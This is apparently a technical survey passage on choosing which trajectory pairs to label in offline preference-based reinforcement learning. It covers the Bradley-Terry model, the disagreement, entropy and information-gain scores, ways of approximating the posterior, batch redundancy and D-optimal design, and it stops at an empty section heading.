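# Choosing which trajectory pairs to label when the offline dataset is fixed

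## The problem: a fixed dataset and a limited number of questions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, to earn as much reward as possible over time. An engineer normally writes the reward as a formula that scores every step. For many tasks, such as producing a natural-looking walk, nobody knows how to write that formula. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people instead watch two short recordings of behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network learns a reward function from their choices, and the policy trains on the learned reward.

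In the offline version, all the behaviour comes from an offline dataset, a fixed collection of recordings, here without rewards. This suits settings where trial and error would be dangerous or slow. Because the dataset is fixed, the main decision left once labelling begins is which pairs of recordings to show people. Random selection draws the pairs uniformly. Active selection uses the labels collected so far to choose the next pairs. This takes extra computation, which is worthwhile only if the chosen pairs lead to a better result than the same number of random ones, including when the people labelling them make mistakes.

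### From recordings to a policy

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) sets out the whole procedure as a single algorithm. One of its datasets records a ball rolling through a maze towards randomly chosen points. Each step contains the ball's position and velocity, the force applied to it, and its next position and velocity. The data doesn't mark any place in the maze as the goal.

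The procedure starts by cutting such recordings into short segments that an annotator can watch as clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used clips of one to two seconds and found that people compared them nearly as fast as single states, while the answers helped the reward model considerably more. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected labels from paid non-experts on segments of 40 to 200 steps, which play back in about two to four seconds.

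In each query, an annotator sees two segments side by side and chooses the one that is better for the task. The instructions can change which one they choose. For a simulated walking robot, Yuan and colleagues told annotators to prefer the robot that moved further to the right, unless it was about to fall and the other was walking normally. Annotators could also rate the two as equal.

To turn these answers into a reward function, nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Let $\hat r(s_t)$ be the reward that the network gives to step $t$, and let $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ be the totals over segments $A$ and $B$. The model assumes that an annotator prefers $A$ with probability

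$$
P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\hat R_A)}{\exp(\hat R_A) + \exp(\hat R_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\hat R_A - \hat R_B)\right)}.
$$

Only the difference between the totals counts. Equal totals give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. (Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players standing for the chance that one beats the other.)

Training then adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs,

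$$
L = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \Big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A) \Big],
$$

where $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose $A$, 0 if the annotator chose $B$, and ½ for a tie. If the annotator chose $A$ and the network had given $A$ a 95% chance, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. Had the network given $A$ a 5% chance, it would add about 3. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the fitting, which becomes important once some of the labels are wrong.

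The annotator judges a whole segment, but the network has to produce a reward for each step. A single label doesn't show which step determined the annotator's judgment. The network can learn this only from many segments that share some kinds of steps and differ in others.

Labelling alternates with training the reward model. In the maze experiments, Shin and colleagues began with five random pairs, because an untrained model gives no useful guidance. They then repeatedly scored the candidate pairs, asked for a label on the one with the highest score, added the answer to the training set, and trained the reward model further. Random selection follows the same steps without the scoring.

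When the label budget runs out, the reward model relabels the offline dataset by assigning a reward to every step, including the great majority that no annotator saw. The result has the same form as an ordinary offline dataset with rewards, so any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy on it. These algorithms mostly keep the policy close to the recorded actions because they cannot try other actions and observe the results.

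### Millions of pairs, tens or thousands of labels

$N$ segments form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. A dataset of a million steps, a common size in this field, yields 5,000 non-overlapping segments of 200 steps, or about 12.5 million pairs. If the segments are 50 steps long, the same dataset yields 20,000 segments and about 200 million pairs. In practice, researchers search a random sample of this query pool, and even the sample is far larger than any labeling budget.

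Query budgets vary by a factor of a few hundred. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports good policies on simulated robot-arm tasks from as few as ten queries. Shin and colleagues used 15 in their smallest maze. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) allowed 60 per task, and Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 for most of their tasks. Even 2,000 labels cover only about one in 6,000 pairs in the smaller pool above.

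Each answer also carries little information. Zhou and Biyik point out that a choice between two options yields at most one bit, and yields that much only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already predicts the answer with well-calibrated 90% confidence, the label supplies less than half a bit on average. An evenly split prediction doesn't guarantee a useful label, because the two clips may be so alike that the annotator chooses at random, which makes the answer unpredictable but worthless. A major purpose of the scoring rules is to distinguish this randomness from uncertainty that a label can reduce.

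Sorting 5,000 segments from worst to best takes about 54,000 bits of information, far more than 2,000 comparisons can supply. The method works because the network generalises. It gives similar rewards to similar states, so a label on one pair shifts the predictions for thousands of others. Some pairs shift more predictions than others, or more important ones, so active selection can improve on random selection. But random pairs also shift many predictions, which makes random selection a stronger baseline than it sounds. Yuan and colleagues note that random sampling is competitive with active selection in many environments.

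### What changes when nobody can record anything new

The idea of choosing which pairs to compare is older than the offline setting. By 2012, Akrour and colleagues were asking people to compare whole trajectories on small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks in 2017, with contractors comparing several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. They chose the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and acknowledged that this rule was crude and made performance worse on some tasks. Shin, Brown and Dragan introduced the fully offline version in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), a workshop paper that they later expanded into the 2023 article. Their central observation was that the segments already exist, so one can search the recordings for informative pairs and replay them.

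In the 2017 system, the policy kept acting in the environment while people labelled clips of its latest behaviour. If the reward model mistakenly gave a high reward for some useless trick, the policy would learn the trick, annotators would see clips of it, and their answers would correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The move to a fixed dataset in 2021 removed this feedback loop. Annotators never see what the new policy does, and if the trick is absent from the recordings, no choice of pairs can expose it.

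A fixed dataset also rules out designing new trajectory pairs for the annotator to compare. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) used a model of the environment to synthesise such pairs. Without a simulator or such a model, the search is limited to pairs in the recordings.

A fixed dataset does, however, allow a fast and thorough search. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the prediction for a pair depends only on the two segments' total predicted rewards, so a reward model needs to process each of the 5,000 segments only once. Each of the 12.5 million pair predictions then takes a subtraction and a logistic function. Shin and colleagues score candidates in parallel on graphics processors and note that the search can stop at any time and return the best pair found so far. The search doesn't require running a robot. The main burden of active selection is refitting the reward model between rounds, which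 keeps annotators waiting.

### What comparisons leave open

Even unlimited, error-free answers would not uniquely determine the reward function. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward $\hat r$ at every step raises the totals of two segments of length $k$ by $kc$ each, so the difference $\hat R_A - \hat R_B$ and every predicted preference stay the same. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and shift the learned rewards to average zero before training the policy.

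If every episode lasts equally long, the constant doesn't change which policy is best. If an episode can end early, because the robot falls or reaches its goal, a positive constant favours staying in the episode and a negative one favours ending it. Shin and colleagues describe this effect for advantage-weighted regression, an offline algorithm that imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well. When the reward is the same everywhere, the algorithm favours longer trajectories if that reward is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. A convention about the average reward can therefore determine whether the policy prefers longer or shorter episodes, even though no annotator expressed that preference.

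The labels also do not determine the scale of the rewards. Zhou and Biyik multiply the totals in the formula by a number $\beta$, which represents how consistently the annotator picks the better segment. Doubling all rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every prediction unchanged. This ambiguity matters less in principle, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policy is best.

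The more serious limit is that the network will output a reward for any state, but the labels constrain it only around the recorded states. Yang and colleagues stress a similar problem in policy training. A learned policy may visit states and take actions in different proportions from the dataset, and estimates of its performance can be badly wrong unless the dataset covers those states and actions adequately. Active selection cannot fix this because it only chooses among recorded segments.

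Even with this restriction, the dataset need not contain the desired behaviour as a whole. In one demonstration by Shin and colleagues, the recordings showed a robot travelling between random points in an open maze, and one of the researchers preferred clips that fitted a counter-clockwise orbit. No segment contained a complete orbit, but the trained policy circled the maze continuously by joining pieces of different trips. The dataset does have to contain the states along the route and the moves that connect them.

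### Two yardsticks

Researchers judge a selection rule in two ways, and much of the apparent disagreement about active selection comes from mixing them up. The first, which takes less computation, is to check how well the reward model predicts held-out labelled pairs. They score these predictions by accuracy, the share that are correct, or by log-likelihood, which also penalises misplaced confidence. The second is to train a policy on the relabelled dataset, run it, and add up the true reward it collects, called its return.

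A reward model that predicts preferences better may not produce a better policy. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks and found clear differences in log-likelihood on held-out pairs. But when they trained policies on the rewards learned with active selection, all five methods reached similar returns, level with or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward.

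One reason is that held-out pairs usually come from the whole pool, whereas a policy depends on particular regions of it. A reward model can reach high accuracy by distinguishing falling robots from standing ones and still be poor at predicting which of two good walks is better. Yang and colleagues base their method on this point, arguing that queries about the reward function in general waste labels on states the best policy would never visit, and that queries should be chosen for what they reveal about the best policy itself.

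Policy training can also magnify small errors in the reward model. It favours behaviour that the model scores highly, so inflated rewards in a few states may barely reduce accuracy but still lead to a worse policy, a failure known as overoptimisation. The unidentified constant can also affect the policy without changing accuracy. Two reward models that differ only by a constant make the same prediction on every held-out pair of equal-length segments, but they may produce different policies where episodes can end early.

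A high return doesn't necessarily mean that the learned reward is accurate. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded actions, so good recordings can produce a good policy whatever the rewards are. Shin and colleagues found that on many standard benchmarks, a reward of zero everywhere did about as well as the true one. Measuring return also requires running the policy, which a person with only a fixed dataset wanted to avoid. The published figures mostly come from simulators, where a failed policy does no harm and the true reward is available for checking.

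## Scoring a pair by the model's uncertainty

The most common method is to choose pairs whose labels the reward model can't yet predict. If a single model predicts 50%, more labels might settle the answer, or the two clips might be equally good. Researchers therefore use several reward models that all fit the labels collected so far. If their predictions for a pair differ, labeling it can help show which model is closer to the truth.

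### The selection loop

Shin and colleagues call their procedure Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL). As in the loop described earlier, they labeled a few random pairs, then repeatedly scored candidate pairs, labeled the best-scoring one and retrained. To measure uncertainty, they tried two ways of getting several reward models. One is an ensemble of seven networks with different random starting weights. The other is a single network with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units. They ran each segment through that network 30 times, with different units off each time, and treated the results as coming from 30 models.

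OPRL was also run on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose state consists of 17 numbers, compared with four for the maze. A reward model for this task needs more labels, so these runs started with 50 random pairs and added ten per round, whereas the maze runs started with five and added one per round.

Shin and colleagues scored pairs with two existing measures, both of which appeared in their 2021 workshop paper. One is disagreement, which Christiano and colleagues had used in 2017, and the other is information gain, which comes from earlier work on active learning. Zhou and Biyik also tested an entropy score. All three use the same predictions and need almost no further computation, but they can rank the same pairs very differently.

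### Three scores

Suppose there are $M$ reward models, and model $i$ gives probability $P_i$ to the annotator preferring segment $A$ to segment $B$.

Disagreement reduces each prediction to a vote for $A$ or $B$. If a share $p$ of the models give $A$ more than 50%, the score is the variance of the votes,

$$
\text{disagreement} = p(1-p).
$$

It is 0 when all the models favour the same segment and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly.

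The entropy score averages the probabilities first and then measures how unpredictable the answer is:

$$
\text{entropy score} = h(\bar P), \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P_i, \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).
$$

The function $h$ gives 1 bit for a prediction of 50% and 0 bits for a certain one.

Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that each model has on its own:

$$
\text{information gain} = h(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h(P_i).
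$$

The subtracted average is the unpredictability that would remain even if we knew which model was right. The difference comes from not knowing which model is right, and a label can reduce only that part.

Here are the scores for four pairs, each with predictions from five models:

| Pair | Predictions | Disagreement | Entropy score | Average entropy of the models | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
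| Firm split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.98 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Faint split | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24 | 1.00 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Tie | 0.5 from all five | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Uneven confidence | 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0 | 0.87 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.16 bits |

In the firm split, the average prediction is 0.41, so the answer is nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss, even though each model is almost certain. If the annotator picks $A$, the two models that predicted 0.95 become 19 times as plausible relative to the other three. In the faint split, the same answer makes the two models that favored $A$ only 1.2 times as plausible, because all five predictions are close to 0.5. Disagreement is 0.24 for both pairs, since a prediction of 0.55 counts as the same vote as a prediction of 0.95.

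Vote counting also undervalues the pair with uneven confidence. All five models favour $A$, so disagreement is 0, yet labelling this pair would supply more than 20 times as much information as labelling the faint split. With five models, the only possible scores are 0, 0.16 and 0.24. Zhou and Biyik search a pool of 150,000 pairs, so thousands of them can easily share the top score, and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. Taking the variance of the probabilities instead of the votes would solve much of this, since it gives 0.19 for the firm split and 0.002 for the faint one.

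A worse problem with the entropy score is that it ranks the tie first, the faint split second and the firm split third. Any large dataset contains many pairs of equally good clips, such as two recordings of a robot lying on the floor, and selecting for maximum entropy will pick them. Their labels give the models no information, so similar pairs keep their high scores in the next round.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) traces this failure to a shortcut that works in other problems. If measurements are equally noisy everywhere, the average subtracted in information gain is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model the noise depends on the pair, because answers are random when the two totals are equal and almost certain when they are far apart. Leaving out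 the average then favours the noisiest pairs.

Information gain looks clearly best in these examples, but it relies on the networks' probabilities being well calibrated. Suppose the five networks are overconfident, and the reward differences behind the faint split are ten times too large. The predictions become about 0.88 and 0.12, and the information gain rises from 0.007 to 0.46 bits. Disagreement doesn't change, because the votes stay the same. Such overconfidence is a real risk with few labels, because once a network predicts every labelled answer correctly, further training can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up all the rewards. This may partly explain why later experiments differ on which of the two scores works better.

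### Measuring information through the answer

The formula for information gain comes from Houlsby and colleagues, who called it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. (Despite the name, BALD is information gain and not the vote variance $p(1-p)$.) Their starting point was the posterior, the probability distribution over reward models given the labels so far. The ideal question is the one that is expected to shrink the entropy of this distribution the most:

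$$
H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, D]\big],
$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D$ for the labels so far and $y$ for the next answer.

Computing this directly is impractical for a neural network. Every candidate pair has two possible answers, and each answer leads to a different posterior, so choosing one question from a pool of 150,000 pairs would take 300,000 refits. Each refit would also require computing the entropy of a distribution over thousands of parameters.

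The expression equals the mutual information between $\theta$ and $y$, which is symmetric. One can therefore compute it using entropies of the answer, which has only two values, instead of entropies of the parameters. This gives the information gain formula above, and a single set of models fitted to the current labels is enough to score the whole pool.

For a Gaussian process, a model in which the reward difference between any two segments has a bell-shaped distribution, Houlsby and colleagues turned this into a formula that needs no sampling at all. If the difference has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is approximately

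$$
h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C=\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi\ln 2}{2}}\approx 1.04.
$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which replaces the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve. Two pairs whose expected reward difference is zero both have an entropy score of exactly 1 bit, but their information gain depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the model is confident that the segments are about equally good, and the gain is 0.005 bits. If $\sigma$ is 3, one segment is probably much better but the labels don't yet show which, and the gain is 0.67 bits.

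Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted answer for two segments of equal length, so comparisons between them can't determine that constant. If the score measures uncertainty about predicted answers, uncertainty about the constant doesn't affect it, and the search doesn't use labels trying to learn the constant.

But the score also counts every other difference between the models, whether or not it affects the final policy. Houlsby and colleagues contrast their approach with decision-theoretic methods, which choose the question expected to reduce the losses from later decisions. They grant that good performance is usually the final goal, but argue that optimizing for it directly often takes too much computation and that the later use may not be known in advance. In offline preference learning the later use is known, because someone will train a policy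 on the rewards. That leaves only the amount of computation as a reason to prefer general information about the reward.

Changing the score or the prior can focus the queries on particular parameters. Houlsby and colleagues derive a version of the score that measures information only about the parameters of interest and averages over the others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which applies preference learning to robots, still selects the query with the greatest mutual information between the answer and the reward weights, but its prior (the distribution over the weights before any labels) is tight for some weights and flat for others. The uncertainty is then mostly about the weights with a flat prior, so the queries mostly target those weights.

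The calculation also covers only the next question. Finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable in general, so nearly everyone picks the best next question, updates the models and repeats. Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that this greedy approach can come close to the optimum. The result assumes an update after every answer, and how much computation each update takes depends on the method used to represent the posterior.

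### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can calculate a neural network's posterior exactly, so the loop approximates it with a small sample of reward models. If that sample is poor, all three scores mismeasure the model's uncertainty.

An ensemble is the simplest substitute. Zhou and Biyik train five networks, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. After each new label, they retrain all five on every label so far, because training only on the latest one would make the networks less accurate on the earlier ones. Shin and colleagues found that varying the starting weights alone made the ensemble diverse enough. However, the spread between the networks' predictions is not guaranteed to match the real uncertainty. Networks with the same architecture may extrapolate in the same wrong way and so give similar predictions for a pair even when the labels contain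 no evidence about it.

A small ensemble also limits how much information gain can be measured. Telling five equally plausible models apart takes at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, and telling seven apart takes at most 2.8. The true uncertainty about a reward function is far larger. The score therefore measures only how well an answer would separate the models in the ensemble, which is reasonable for choosing one question but poor for planning many. In the OPRL tests, doubling the ensemble from 7 to 14 networks made training take much longer and brought little or no benefit.

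*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses preference data for language models using an ensemble that takes less compute. It freezes one large pretrained network, trains only a set of small reward networks on top of it, and measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of their outputs. This makes retraining fast, but all the small networks receive the same features as input, so their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty about anything those features fail to represent.

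Dropout needs only one trained network. Its 30 or 100 "models" are the same network with different units switched off, so drawing more samples requires only more predictions. However, Zhou and Biyik cite several studies in which dropout approximated the posterior poorly. One possible reason is that the dropout rate is fixed. In their set-up, each unit has a 30% chance of being switched off, however many labels have been collected, so the predictions may keep varying even after there are enough labels to determine the answer.

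The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. The steeper the rise in a given direction, the more tightly the labels constrain the weights in that direction. A Gaussian that is narrower in the more tightly constrained directions then serves as the posterior, and one can draw as many models from it as needed. Because it describes only the area around a single solution, it misses very different weights that fit the labels equally well.

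Last-layer sampling first trains the whole network by gradient descent, then holds all but the final layer fixed and uses a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm to sample plausible weights for that layer. The algorithm takes a random walk through the possible weights and spends more time at values that fit the labels better. The method can represent distributions of any shape, but only over the final layer's weights. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the walk took 520 steps after every new label, which made this the slowest method they compared.

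Zhou and Biyik propose a Kalman filter, a technique that engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the network's weights take the place of the object's position, and each label is a measurement. Tracking all the weights would require a table of how every weight varies with every other. For HalfCheetah, a network of the size they use has about 5,400 weights, so the table would have 29 million entries. They instead allow the weights to move only within a small subspace,

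$$
\theta = \theta_* + Wz,
$$

where $\theta_*$ is a starting point, $z$ is a list of 200 numbers and the fixed matrix $W$ translates them into changes to the full network. The table for $z$ has 40,000 entries.

The filter keeps a Gaussian belief about $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Let $P$ be its prediction that the annotator prefers $A$, and let $y$ be 1 if the annotator does and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside a small amount of noise added at each step, the update is

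$$
\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y-P), \qquad K = \frac{\Sigma g}{g^\top \Sigma g + v}, \qquad g = P(1-P)\left(\nabla \hat R_A - \nabla \hat R_B\right).
$$

The vector $g$ describes how the prediction would change if $z$ changed, and $v$ is a fixed allowance for noise in the label. The update is larger when the model is still uncertain in the direction that affects this pair's prediction. It also depends on the factor $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at a prediction of 50% but about 0.05 at 95%. A single label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore has a limited effect, which protects against annotator mistakes but slows correction when the model is confidently wrong.

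The filter needs only the newest label, because its belief already summarises the earlier ones. Zhou and Biyik report training times of about 12 minutes for the filter, 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer sampling. The ensemble took roughly five times as long as the filter. The other methods spend much of their training time retraining on old labels, and when this retraining was cut to match the filter's compute, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn the preferences. However, the filter's belief is a single Gaussian, so it can't represent two very different explanations of the same labels.

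The timings also confirm that refitting the models takes far longer than scoring the pairs. The Laplace method took 354 minutes with random selection and less than a minute longer with active selection. For the filter, the difference was about two minutes. But the random runs also updated the posterior after every label, which random selection doesn't require. Someone who draws pairs at random can collect all the labels first and train the reward model once, so random selection saves much more time in practice than these timings suggest.

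The delay can rule out the loop when people are waiting at a screen to answer. In a small user study, Shin and colleagues couldn't update the ensemble fast enough between questions, so they had each participant label 100 random pairs and then used the active rules to choose among those pairs. This works for research, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels people have to give.

### The first few labels

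Before any pairs are labeled, each network's prediction depends only on its random starting weights, so its vote on any pair is effectively a coin toss. With seven networks, the votes split 4 to 3 on about 55% of pairs, so more than half the pool ties for the maximum disagreement score. Selecting by disagreement at this stage is little different from selecting at random. This is the cold start problem, and the usual solution is to start by labeling randomly chosen pairs.

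The initial random pairs can take up a large part of the label budget. After ten active rounds, they accounted for a third of the labels in the OPRL runs, or 5 of 15 in the maze and 50 of 150 for HalfCheetah. This would reduce the overall advantage of active selection even if the active labels were much more informative.

Shin and colleagues varied the number of randomly chosen starting pairs on HalfCheetah. Selecting later pairs by ensemble disagreement produced better policies than random selection with 25, 50 and 100 starting pairs, and the gap was widest at 50. They argue that 25 labels are too few to make the ensemble's disagreement informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without active selection. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one task and three runs per setting. If it is right, active selection helps only in a middle range, and finding that range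 for a new task would require trying several starting sizes, which would use more labels than the method is likely to save.

Zhou and Biyik started all five methods with far fewer labels, just eight. Their filter also uses these labels to find its subspace. They train an ordinary network on the labels for 420 steps, record how the weights move, and form $W$ from the main directions of movement. If there are no starting labels, $W$ can be formed from random directions instead.

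### Choosing several pairs at once

Choosing pairs in batches suits annotators, who often work in parallel, and avoids retraining the models after each of 2,000 answers. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) also cites the common assumption that one extra example hardly changes a deep network. However, filling a batch of ten with the ten highest-scoring pairs can work very poorly, because pairs that score high for the same reason tend to carry the same information.

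Suppose the pool contains two nearly identical copies of the firm split from the table. Each has an information gain of 0.69 bits, so their scores add up to 1.38. But the annotator's answer to one makes the answer to the other mostly predictable, so the two labels together yield only 0.85 bits, 0.16 more than the first alone. Ten copies would score 6.9 bits in total but could never yield more than 0.97, the amount needed to tell the group of two models from the group of three.

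In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) demonstrated the effect on images of handwritten digits. They included three copies of every training image, each with slight random noise, and chose images for labelling in batches of ten. Taking the images with the highest information gain gave worse results than choosing at random. Even on the original dataset, without deliberate repeats, taking the top scores needed a median of 120 labels to reach 90% accuracy. Scoring each batch as a whole, so that shared information counts only once, needed 90 labels.

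Recorded trajectories resemble the tripled dataset more than the original. A robot that walks steadily produces hundreds of segments that look almost the same, and if the segments overlap in time, neighbouring ones share most of their steps. Pairing adds more repetition, because in a pool of 5,000 segments each one appears in 4,999 pairs. If the models are very unsure about the total reward of one strange segment, many of its pairs will score high, and the annotator may see that segment ten times in a row. Ten pairs drawn at random from the same pool involve twenty different segments about 96% of the time, so an active rule needs an explicit way to vary the segments if it is to match random selection on variety.

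Scoring the batch as a whole doesn't fully solve the problem. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* notes that the method rarely works for batches of more than 5 to 10 items, and *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in which it still selects the same point twice.

The effect of redundancy on trajectory pairs is less clear than the digit experiment suggests. OPRL's selection step doesn't prevent near-duplicates, yet when Shin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 pairs per round on HalfCheetah, selecting by disagreement beat random selection at every size. It did best with 10 pairs and worse by about the same amount with 5 and 20, whereas redundancy alone would cause a steady decline as the rounds got larger. But the researchers had tuned the other training settings for rounds of 10 and averaged only three runs, so the test could easily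 have missed a moderate loss from redundancy.

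## Theory: which pairs the guarantees say to label

Uncertainty scores rate each pair separately, while coverage-seeking selection evaluates the labelled pairs as a set, by how well their labels together would determine the reward function. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as optimal experimental design, and the guarantees for choosing pairs draw heavily on their results. The theory is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

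### What a label measures

Suppose that each segment has $d$ numerical features, such as the distance a robot covered, the energy it used and the time it spent on the ground. Suppose also that a segment $A$ with feature vector $\phi_A$ has total reward $\theta^\top\phi_A$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of $d$ weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability $P$ that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ then depends only on $\theta^\top x$, where $x = \phi_A - \phi_B$ is the difference in features. A label therefore gives information about the weights only along the direction of $x$. For example, if a robot uses the same energy in both segments, labels on that pair cannot show how much energy matters, however many annotators compare them.

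For $n$ labelled pairs with differences $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the information matrix is

$$
V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top .
$$

The estimated reward difference for a new pair with feature difference $z$ has a variance roughly proportional to $z^\top V^{-1} z$. This variance is small if many labelled pairs differ in the same way as the new one. $V$ doesn't depend on the annotators' labels, so under these assumptions one can work out how informative a set of pairs will be before anyone labels them.

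### D-optimal design

After labelling, the plausible values of $\theta$ fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V}$. A D-optimal design is the choice of pairs that maximises $\det V$ and so minimises this volume.

Take a pool in which 90% of the pairs differ by one unit in one feature and in nothing else, while the other 10% differ by one unit in a second feature only. Here are three ways to spend 20 labels:

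| Common and rare pairs | $\det V$ | Variance, common direction | Variance, rare direction | Average variance over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 2 (random, on average) | 36 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 15 and 5 | 75 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 10 and 10 (D-optimal) | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The balanced choice cuts the variance in the worse direction fivefold compared with a typical random draw. Random selection would need 100 labels on average to collect ten rare pairs. It also has a 12% chance of finding no rare pair in 20 draws, which would leave the second weight undetermined.

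The last column shows that the balanced choice measures the common direction less precisely. Averaged over the pool, the gain and the loss cancel exactly, so on held-out pairs from the same pool the two reward models would estimate reward differences equally well on average. The balanced choice helps only if the rare feature matters more to the policy than its share of the pool suggests. It probably does if the rare pairs are the ones in which a robot falls, but the extra labels are wasted if the pairs differ only in the colour of the floor.

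D-optimal design is closely related to the uncertainty scores. Adding one pair changes the determinant by a simple rule:

$$
\det(V + xx^\top) = \det(V)\,\big(1 + x^\top V^{-1}x\big).
$$

The pair that raises the determinant most is therefore the one whose reward difference is most uncertain. After 18 common and 2 rare labels, another rare pair would multiply the determinant by 1.5 and another common one by only 1.06. Because $V$ doesn't depend on the answers, one can add the chosen pair to it and rescore the rest of the pool before anyone labels anything. Near-copies of the chosen pair then score lower, so they don't fill the batch.

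Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a D-optimal design also minimises the largest variance of any candidate in the pool (G-optimality). *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this equivalence to choose comparisons, because the determinant is easier to optimise than the largest variance. Under an optimal design, the largest variance is exactly $d/n$, or 2/20 in the example. An optimal design needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs, which is 666 for 36 features, however large the pool is.

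### A guarantee for the reward model

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to lists of items, of which a pair is the shortest. Their method, Dope, computes the best proportions once, draws questions at random in those proportions, and fits the weights after all the answers have arrived. For pairs, they prove that with probability $1-\delta$ the largest squared error in any predicted reward difference is at most of order

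$$
\frac{d^2 + d\log(1/\delta)}{n}.
$$

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this bound. For uniform sampling, Mukherjee and colleagues consider a pool of $L$ pairs in which only one involves a particular feature. Uniform sampling labels that pair $n/L$ times on average, and the same proof then gives an error of order $dL/n$, which grows with the pool. With 2,000 pairs and 500 random labels, there is a 78% chance that the pair is never labeled. They prove an upper bound on Dope's error, but not that Dope is close to the best possible method.

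The matrix $V$ leaves out how predictable each answer is. The exact information in a label is $P(1-P)\,xx^\top$, but $P$ depends on the unknown weights. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the weights and the feature vectors have length at most 1. Reward differences then can't exceed 2, so $P(1-P)$ lies between 0.105 and 0.25, and leaving it out distorts the relative value of two pairs by a factor of at most 2.4.

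Without such a limit, the shortcut favours questions that are too easy. If one pair has a true reward difference of 3 and another has twice the feature difference, and so a reward difference of 6, $V$ counts the second as four times as informative. Its label actually supplies less than a quarter as much information as the first, because almost every annotator would give the same answer. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a design that adapts to the answers so far, and saw no benefit for pairs. This suggests that, for linear rewards of limited size, most of the gain comes from choosing varied questions and little from reacting to the answers.

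In experiments averaged over 100 runs, Dope ordered answers correctly with fewer labels than any other method tested. On 2,000 questions with two answers each, from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, it needed 300 labels to match what uniform sampling and two other methods achieved with 1,000. On a synthetic problem with lists of four, it needed 60 instead of 100. The items were vectors or embedded texts, not trajectories, and all the labels were simulated. For the Anthropic data, the researchers fitted a linear model to the real preferences and generated the labels from that model. The threefold reduction in labels is therefore what optimal design can achieve when its assumptions hold exactly.

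The design can be computed even for millions of pairs. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm repeatedly shifts weight to the pair with the largest current variance. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) replaces the exhaustive search at each step with a randomised approximation, which matters most for longer lists. The design is computed before labelling starts, so annotators don't wait for a reward model to retrain.

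### From labelled pairs to a policy

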